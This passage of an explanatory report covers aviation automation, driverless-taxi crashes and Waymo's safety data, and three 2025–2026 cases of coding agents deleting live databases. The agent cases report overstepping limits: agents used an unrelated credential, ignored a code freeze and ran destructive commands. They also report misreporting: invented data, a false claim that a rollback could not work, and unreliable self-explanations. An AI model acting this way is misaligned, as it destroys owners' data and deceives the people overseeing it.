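A rough calculation shows why the FAA might have thought it could wait for the fix instead of grounding the aircraft, despite the estimate of 15 crashes. A fleet of 4,800 flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would mean one in about 9,600 aircraft-years. Even if all 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 had been flying since December, they would have accumulated only about 226 aircraft-years by July. The chance of a crash before the fix would be about 2%.

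If half of all crews failed, instead of one in 100, the expected number of crashes before July would rise from 0.02 to about 1.2. The decision to keep flying depended almost entirely on the assumption about pilots, and the FAA already had a reason to question it. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault, one had crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of seeing a failure in the first two would be about 2%. Two flights are a tiny sample, and investigators learned of the first only because the second crashed, so the true failure rate may have been well below half. But even a rate far below half would have made the risk much greater than the FAA thought.

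The Ethiopian aircraft crashed 14 weeks after the estimate. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. In 2022, a National Academies panel reviewed the FAA's method and made 13 recommendations, but the agency refused to discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian.

The redesigned MCAS looks much like the one on the tanker. Boeing says the new version turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

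### Überlingen, 2002

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for aircraft that get too close. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last 50 seconds.

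TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic. Seven seconds later, a controller in Zurich noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Another seven seconds later, when its crew had just started to descend, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller, who then repeated his order. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft were descending. They collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people.

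The controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace alone from two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict warning on his radar, and the backup telephone was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through. The Zurich controller missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending, which came while another aircraft was calling on a different frequency.

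The BFU found the instructor's decision understandable. The controller sounded urgent, and the instructor may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. According to the aviation writer James Albright, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a conflict under US rules, but the international rules did not cover it. He also describes a near miss between two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people in January 2001, in very similar circumstances.

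The BFU judged that the controller's order, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, so this was not simply a case of the machine being right and the controller wrong. Either instruction would have worked if both crews had acted on the same plan. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

A rule about which instruction has priority would have prevented this. There is good reason for the rule to favour TCAS, because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft and the controller could not see its instructions to them. The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and that they never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

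### Saving pilots who cannot act

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious after a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and pulls the aircraft up if a crash is imminent. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

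Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, and the counts depend on someone's judgement of whether a pilot would have recovered unaided. In some cases there is little doubt. According to Edwards Air Force Base, one student pilot blacked out during a training flight and the system pulled the aircraft up.

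The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, though that figure is harder to check than the individual rescues. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in the last two months of 2014, while the air force was still starting to install the system. Within four months of its introduction, the system had saved two other pilots.

### Who should prevail

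| | MCAS before the crashes | TCAS | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Lower the nose when the wing may stall | Keep two aircraft apart | Pull up before hitting the ground |
| Inputs | One exposed sensor | Signals exchanged between the aircraft | Flight path and terrain map |
| How the pilot can override it | Trim back each time, or cut off the electric trim | Fly differently | Use the override |
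| Effect of a false activation | Repeated push towards the ground | An unnecessary climb or descent | An unnecessary pull-up |

All three systems have a narrow task, so a narrow task alone does not make a machine safe. It helps if designers use it to restrict when the machine can act. The Air Combat Command requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Boeing also restricted MCAS to rare conditions at first, but later widened those conditions, and a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

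The direction in which a mistake sends the aircraft also matters. If Auto GCAS pulls up unnecessarily, the aircraft usually ends up further from the ground. This could still be dangerous, for example in close formation, which is one reason to keep such activations rare. A false MCAS activation soon after take-off pushed an airliner towards the ground when it had little height to lose. Boeing therefore needed much stronger evidence of a stall than one sensor could provide before letting MCAS act.

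People often propose giving the pilot final authority as a general safeguard, and this would have been right for the MAX. The Lion Air pilots had a clue that one sensor was wrong, because only the captain's stick shaker was running. MCAS used only one sensor's reading and did not allow for the possibility that it was false, like the wrongly certain robot in the off-switch game. But according to the House Transportation Committee, the alert meant to tell pilots that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. Final authority was of little use to pilots without that alert, an explanation of what MCAS was doing, or an override that worked the first time.

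At Überlingen, the instructor in command had final authority and used it to overrule TCAS and follow the wrong instruction. The aircraft were closing at about 710 knots in the dark, and the BFU concluded that neither crew could have judged the danger by eye in time. The instructor had no better information than TCAS, so there was nothing to gain by overruling it. An unconscious fighter pilot has no information at all, so a system that waited for the pilot's approval would be useless.

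Priority should therefore go to the human or machine with the better information in the time available, allowing for how bad each one's mistakes would be. Someone usually has to decide this in advance, because people in an emergency may have only seconds. Any fixed rule will sometimes favour the wrong side, so the BFU left pilots free to disregard TCAS if obeying it would endanger the aircraft. That exception is narrow enough for a crew to apply under pressure if they have practised it.

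## Driverless taxis: the Cruise crash and Waymo's record

An airline crew can try to overrule the software, but a driverless taxi has nobody on board who can drive. The software has to recognise danger, choose a response and reach a safe state by itself, with advice from remote staff if there is time. In October 2023, a taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), failed to do this and dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. Its competitor Waymo has since collected some of the strongest evidence that handing control to software can make people safer, although its cars have also repeated one another's mistakes across the whole fleet.

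### A pedestrian under the car

After the crash, Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the agencies that regulate driverless taxis.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman stepped into a crosswalk against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The Cruise car was travelling beside the Nissan at about 18 mph. Its software had tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly but did not model what might happen if they collided. The Nissan carried her for 1.7 seconds and then threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked only in the last quarter of a second and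 hit her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent calculated that to avoid her, the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. A reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

The car's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Then it pulled forward, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

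Cruise had programmed its cars to respond according to what they had hit and where. If a car hit a person head-on, it was supposed to make an emergency stop. If the software detected a side impact, the car was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop there, away from traffic. To locate the impact, the software checked where it had last tracked nearby objects. Just before the collision, the lidar used for this check detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

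Even then, the car had no reason to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because one of its wheels had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction.

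The pull-over rule was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, and it usually makes sense. But it works only if the software correctly identifies what the car has hit. If the software may be wrong, moving is the more dangerous error, because it may kill somebody under the car, while staying put unnecessarily blocks traffic for a while. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. It is unclear how much of the woman's injury came from the dragging, but the dragging was much easier to prevent than the first impact. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and developed an update that it said would have kept this car stationary.

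Remote staff had no chance to help, because the car began to move again 1.8 seconds after it hit the woman and had stopped for good within nine seconds. Cruise's internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw, according to Fortune (2024). In notes from Cruise's interviews, one remote worker recalled seeing and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over.

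### What Cruise left out

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a message that the car had moved again with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met regulators later that day. Cruise planned to show the regulators a video of the dragging and let it "speak for itself".

Internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly at three of the meetings, including those with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. At a fourth meeting, with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments, the video played properly, and the officials saw what had happened and asked about it.

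Quinn Emanuel found that senior staff had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision. They were right that the Nissan had caused it, but they kept giving the press an account that ended before the Cruise car's second movement. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. It accused the company of failing to disclose the second movement, which the department had learned about from another agency. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and cut 24% of its staff.

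Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. That finding deserves some caution because the firm did not interview the regulators and could not determine which video Cruise had shown the DMV. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the report leaves out GM's internal discussions. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. Cruise's written report the day after the crash omitted the dragging, as did another report ten days after the crash. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors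 deferred the case.

The omission mattered for safety as well as trust. Every Cruise car had the same instructions about what to do after a collision, so regulators could not judge whether the rest of the fleet should stay on the road without knowing how this car had behaved.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Before this crash, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, but that is too few miles to learn much about rare events. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, its cars were in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have been.

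To estimate what human drivers would have done, Waymo builds a benchmark from public records.

1. It takes police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Freeways are left for later, when it has more miles on them.
2. It counts the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A taxi company's record resembles the second figure, so the human figure has to be of the same kind.
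3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crash rates differ greatly between neighbourhoods.
4. For injuries of any severity, it raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbags.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault.

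| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard calculation for small counts, and treat the human rate as known exactly. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo does not count a crash in this category until it has the police report. If two more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

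### How well the comparison holds up

Outsiders can check much of this because Waymo publishes the crash identifiers and mileage behind its figures, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed journals. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praises the company for making the data available to independent researchers, which is not an endorsement of the result.

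Insurance claims provide partly independent evidence of Waymo's safety. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25 million miles of the company's driving and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The modern safety equipment in Waymo's cars therefore explains little of their advantage.

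The reduction in crashes where an airbag deploys is just as large as the reduction in injuries. This suggests that Waymo's injury numbers aren't lower just because its cars sometimes travel empty, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The human benchmark is more open to dispute. San Francisco's human rate of serious crashes is almost four times that of Phoenix, so the comparison depends a good deal on how Waymo weights different places. The benchmark also lacks mileage data by time of day, although driving late at night is riskier. For injuries of any severity, dropping the adjustment for unreported crashes would lower the reduction from 82% to about 74%. But even if the true human figure for serious-injury crashes were half as high, at 29 instead of 58, Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer.

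The average human driver is also a fairly low standard. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. To match Waymo's record of three serious crashes, they would have to be about 19 times as safe as the average driver, or more than six times as safe at the end of the confidence interval least favourable to Waymo. Some very careful people may be that safe, but it seems unlikely that sober drivers as a group are.

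The improvement also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle rear-ended another, and these made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. This could be because other drivers often ran into the back of its taxis, but Waymo does not publish who was at fault.

The evidence strongly suggests that driverless taxis are better than human drivers at ordinary driving on these cities' surface streets, but this does not mean they are better in every situation.

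### One mistake, 3,000 cars

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped school bus (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*). Schools in Austin were reporting similar incidents. Two features, each with a sensible purpose, had combined to cause the problem.

Waymo had programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. This instruction caused no known trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars with the new software stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

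All 3,067 cars with the software had the fault. The first known incident was on 22 September, and Waymo finished installing a fix eight weeks later, on 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The worked example describes the same kind of shared fault.

Shared software also makes a fleet faster to correct than human drivers. Waymo installed its correction in every car within 12 days of having it ready. No city could retrain 3,000 human drivers that fast, and many of them would forget the lesson.

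But the violations continued after the correction. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were boarding and leaving their buses. Waymo refused, saying it believed its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The following month, a car in Austin passed a bus because the remote worker gave it a wrong answer, an error the software changes could not have prevented.

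On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove off while a student was crossing the street. The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

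Human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses, as some did during the January incident in Austin. Waymo's cars may well do this less often per bus, but the company has not published a comparison. Its safety board considered how often people break the rule and still decided to issue a recall. That was sensible, because a known fault is worth repairing even in a car that is safer than the average driver.

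### Closed lanes, floods and police signals

Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with other unusual situations. One recall in 2026 covered cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. In another, NHTSA warned that the software could drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo stopped freeway driving while it worked on the problem and later resumed it.

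The same kind of error then recurred. Waymo recorded eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In another incident, a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its markets. By the end of the month it had issued two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. It had fixed one problem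 and was still working on the other.

Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. But construction crews work on foot where they expect no traffic, so a car that enters their lane at speed could kill several people. The 95% figure does not measure this risk, because the comparison excludes freeways.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Perhaps no driver could have avoided the crash. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating it, and the NTSB is also still investigating the school bus incidents in Austin.

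Waymo's average cannot reveal faults of this kind quickly, because it combines every version of the software since the company began driving without human drivers. Even if a new release caused no serious injuries, Waymo would need to drive it about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers at avoiding them. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so this would take weeks, by which time every car might have the new version. The fault with school buses would not have appeared in the injury figures at all, because no one was hurt.

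### When every car asks for help at once

Waymo's safety figures measure a system that includes its remote staff. Their advice is most useful when the car has stopped somewhere safe and can wait. They cannot prevent a collision that develops in a second or two, and a wrong answer from them can make a stationary car move.

The arrangement also depends on the cars needing help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many requests came in at once that responses were slow, and cars stood still in the streets.

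If 70 remote workers support 3,000 cars and one car in a hundred needs help at the same time, 30 workers are busy and 40 are free. If a citywide event causes one car in ten to need help, the 70 workers receive 300 requests. More staff would help, but employing enough for a rare emergency would be expensive. The better remedy is probably software that can handle a dark traffic signal without help. That would remove a human check, which is safe only if the software handles dark signals reliably.

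A car is normally safe once it stops, though it may be a nuisance to other traffic. Stopping is less safe for a fleet, because dozens of stationary taxis at important intersections may hold up an ambulance.

### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful. The calculation is short. In 2013, Americans died on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a true rate of r deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is

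e^(−rn)

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than the human rate, n must be large enough for this chance to fall to 5% when r is 1.09 per 100 million. That gives

n = ln(20) ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a one in twenty chance of driving that far without killing anyone. Waymo's 271 million miles would fall just short even with no deaths.

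But people have already died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the statistics have to include such crashes because the human figures also include blameless drivers. Each death increases the distance Waymo's cars must drive to show that they have a lower fatality rate than human drivers.

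| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 | Highest rate consistent with 271.3 million miles, per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 1.10 |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.75 |
| 2 | 578 million | 2.32 |
| 3 | 711 million | 2.86 |

Failing this test does not show that a fleet is dangerous. A fleet whose true death rate is 80% below the human rate would still have about a 45% chance of at least one death in its first 275 million miles. If it had one death in that distance, it would have to drive another 160 million miles without a second to pass.

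The national rate is also an imperfect standard because it covers every kind of road, while Waymo drives mostly in cities. It counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, so the comparison is too strict for Waymo. A fair comparison would use the local rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes. Waymo says it will use such a benchmark once it has driven enough miles.

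Until then, the best evidence about deaths is indirect. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations by the manufacturer are weaker evidence than miles on the road, but their results are consistent with the road data.

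Faults shared by every car make the mileage calculation less reliable, and more driving cannot fully fix this. The formula assumes that the risk is the same for every mile and that one death does not make another more likely. But a software update can change the risk for every car overnight, and a fault that kills one person may kill others before anyone finds it. If Waymo had driven 275 million miles without a death, that record would be good evidence about the software that drove those miles, but much weaker evidence about the next version.

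## Coding agents that deleted live data, 2025 and 2026

A coding agent that gets stuck can stop and ask the programmer. A driverless taxi that cannot interpret a street can also stop, but that is less safe because it may block traffic. In three cases in 2025 and 2026, coding agents carried on instead of stopping and deleted databases that people were using. All three owners got their data back, but two of them depended on copies they had not known about.

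### Why one command can destroy a company's records

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software. It can run the same commands as the programmer who gave it the task, including those that delete data.

Programmers usually keep two versions of a service, a live one that customers use, called production, and a test one where mistakes should do no harm, called staging. Both often run on a cloud provider's computers, which programs control by sending requests. Each request needs a credential, such as a token, which Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* compares to a digital key. The provider checks whether the token permits the request, but not whether the request is sensible or whether a person, a script or an AI agent sent it.

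A small company may keep all its records in one database on one storage volume, a kind of virtual disk. A single short request can delete the volume, even if it holds years of work.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

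1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a problem with a credential.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed deletions.
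4. It sent Railway a request to delete the volume, which held the production database. Railway did so without asking for confirmation, and the volume's backups went too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup that PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

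The 30 hours often reported as the length of the outage is the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with three months of records missing. Railway recovered those records on Sunday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and its chief executive said that restoring the data took 30 minutes once he was in contact with Crane. Most of the delay was apparently in reaching someone who could restore it. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that PocketOS got all its data back.

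### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app by describing it to an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to change anything without permission. On the ninth day, he found that it had deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

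The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, which the software did not enforce. Afterwards, Replit's chief executive promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now works on the test database and, for most apps, can view live data only through a read-only copy. An agent that ignored a freeze would therefore do much less damage.

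The agent also invented data, probably out of a habit that had little to do with hiding anything. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin was already complaining about fake data on the eighth day, before he discovered the deletion. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a register of incidents, describes the fake data as an attempt to cover up the deletion, and SaaStr also says the agent tried to conceal what it had done. The OECD entry also wrongly calls the data loss permanent.

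Lemkin had feared the same, because the agent told him that rolling the database back to an earlier version would not work. He recovered the data anyway. The Stack quotes a Replit guide describing a rollback that covers database changes, so he could have checked the agent's claim. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged it.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online data engineering courses. On 26 February 2026, he was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a list of what it has built, called a state file, and treats that list as correct. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev posted as alexeyondata, explains what went wrong.

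1. Claude advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from that of the course platform. He combined them anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform assumed that nothing existed and began building duplicates of everything. He noticed and stopped it.
3. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets.
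4. Claude replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. Claude then announced that it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the list, because this would be simpler than removing items individually. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead.

The command deleted the course platform, including its database, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. One table in the database had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev paid for a faster support service, and Amazon's staff found a backup that he could not see in his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

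Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the same command would have done much less harm if Claude had not swapped the state files. Grigorev was on the loop, with time to read the command and the means to stop it, but he did not know that the list had changed.

### The agent's "confession"

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this reply as an admission on the record. The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of bad software, objects that a language model cannot confess to anything.

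When someone asks an agent to explain itself, the model receives the conversation so far, including its rules, the commands it ran and the user's complaint, and generates a likely reply. The reply can be accurate about anything in that record, as when the agent correctly said that nobody had asked it to delete a volume. But the record may not show why the model chose that command, so the model may just produce a plausible reason. Live Science adds that agents can be sycophantic, and an angry user is likely to get an apology. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A person might well say this after such a mistake, which is enough to explain why a model would write it.

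The PocketOS agent also quoted a rule that prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The agent had not broken this rule as written, because deleting a storage volume is not a git command, but a careful programmer would have understood that the rule's purpose covered the deletion too. The ban on guessing, which the agent also quoted, fits better.

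An experiment would provide better evidence. Someone could put the same agent in the same situation many times, change one thing at a time, such as the wording of a rule, and count the deletions. Crane's post does not mention such a test.

The owners' accounts are the main evidence for all three cases, and they have weaknesses too. Crane wrote his after contacting lawyers and before the data came back, and he blames Cursor and Railway but not PocketOS. Railway also had reasons to blame a "rogue customer AI", as its chief executive did. Cursor and Anthropic had made no statement when the data came back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Still, Crane and Railway agree about the token and the command, so the basic sequence of events is fairly certain. Grigorev's account is easier to believe because it reflects badly on him.

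### Did the model fail, or the people who gave it access?

Crane blames the technology. He had paid for what he considered the best model available and given it written safety rules, and it still deleted his data. The case against the model is strongest at Replit, where the instruction was very clear. It is also strong at PocketOS, because taking a credential from an unrelated file goes well beyond a routine task. It is weaker at DataTalks.Club, where Claude had recommended a safer setup and the owner overruled it.

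The Daily WTF mostly blames PocketOS. The company left a powerful token in plain text, relied on one provider for both its service and its recent backups, and missed a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The site also suggests that the team had switched off Cursor's requests for approval, but this is an inference. Crane says he thought the company was protected. Grigorev calls his own incident "my fault".

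Railway's design also contributed. A customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion request sent by a program took effect at once. People could evidently make this mistake too, and Railway had been told of a case 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April, a customer wrote in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same kind of request. In another thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, the customer wrote that they had been trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

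One way to compare the explanations is to ask which single change would have prevented each loss.

| Change | PocketOS | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows its instructions and checks what it is deleting | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion |
| The agent has no credential that can delete live data | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion |
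| A person must approve the deletion | Probably prevents it | Probably prevents it | Probably does not, because Grigorev saw the command and let it run |
| The owner can easily undo the deletion | Shortens the disruption | Shortens the disruption | Shortens the disruption |

Either a more careful model or stricter limits on access would have prevented all three deletions, so a more useful question is which change a company can rely on.

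### Instructions and enforced limits

Suppose that once a week, at each company, the agent meets a problem that it thinks it could solve by deleting something, and that it handles this correctly 999 times out of 1,000. A single company would have an accident about once every 19 years on average. But if 100,000 companies used the agent, there would be about 100 accidents a week. These numbers are invented, but they show how an owner could reasonably feel safe while stories of deleted databases kept appearing.

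Counting such incidents reveals little about the risk. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents did harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage. The 188 cases could also mean a high failure rate or a tiny one, depending on how many tasks agents completed. Surveys of whether companies have ever had a "rogue agent" have the same problem, and the answers also depend on what each company counts as rogue.

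A credential without permission to delete live data prevents an agent from deleting it, whatever the model does. But PocketOS could not easily have obtained one. Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower tokens but concedes that its website did not make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF tried creating a token and found that even the narrowest kind allowed any action within one environment, such as production. A token for managing the live service's domains could therefore also delete its data. PocketOS's best option was to keep the token where the agent could not read it.

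Blocking particular commands is less reliable, because there are often several ways to delete the same thing. Grigorev's agent switched to "terraform destroy" when it could not finish removing the duplicates by another method. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as by text message. The Daily WTF is sceptical, since cloud providers generally treat a valid credential as proof that the sender meant the request. Confirmations would also interrupt scripts that routinely delete old data. A person who has to approve many requests will tend to approve any that look sensible, and Grigorev did so when he had only one to review.

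Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, whether a person or a program requests them, and it delays deleting the backups too. This seems the better remedy for a deleted database, because nobody has to be alert at the right moment and the owner will usually notice the loss quickly. A delay would help much less with invented records like those at Replit, which could go unnoticed for weeks and end up in the backups.

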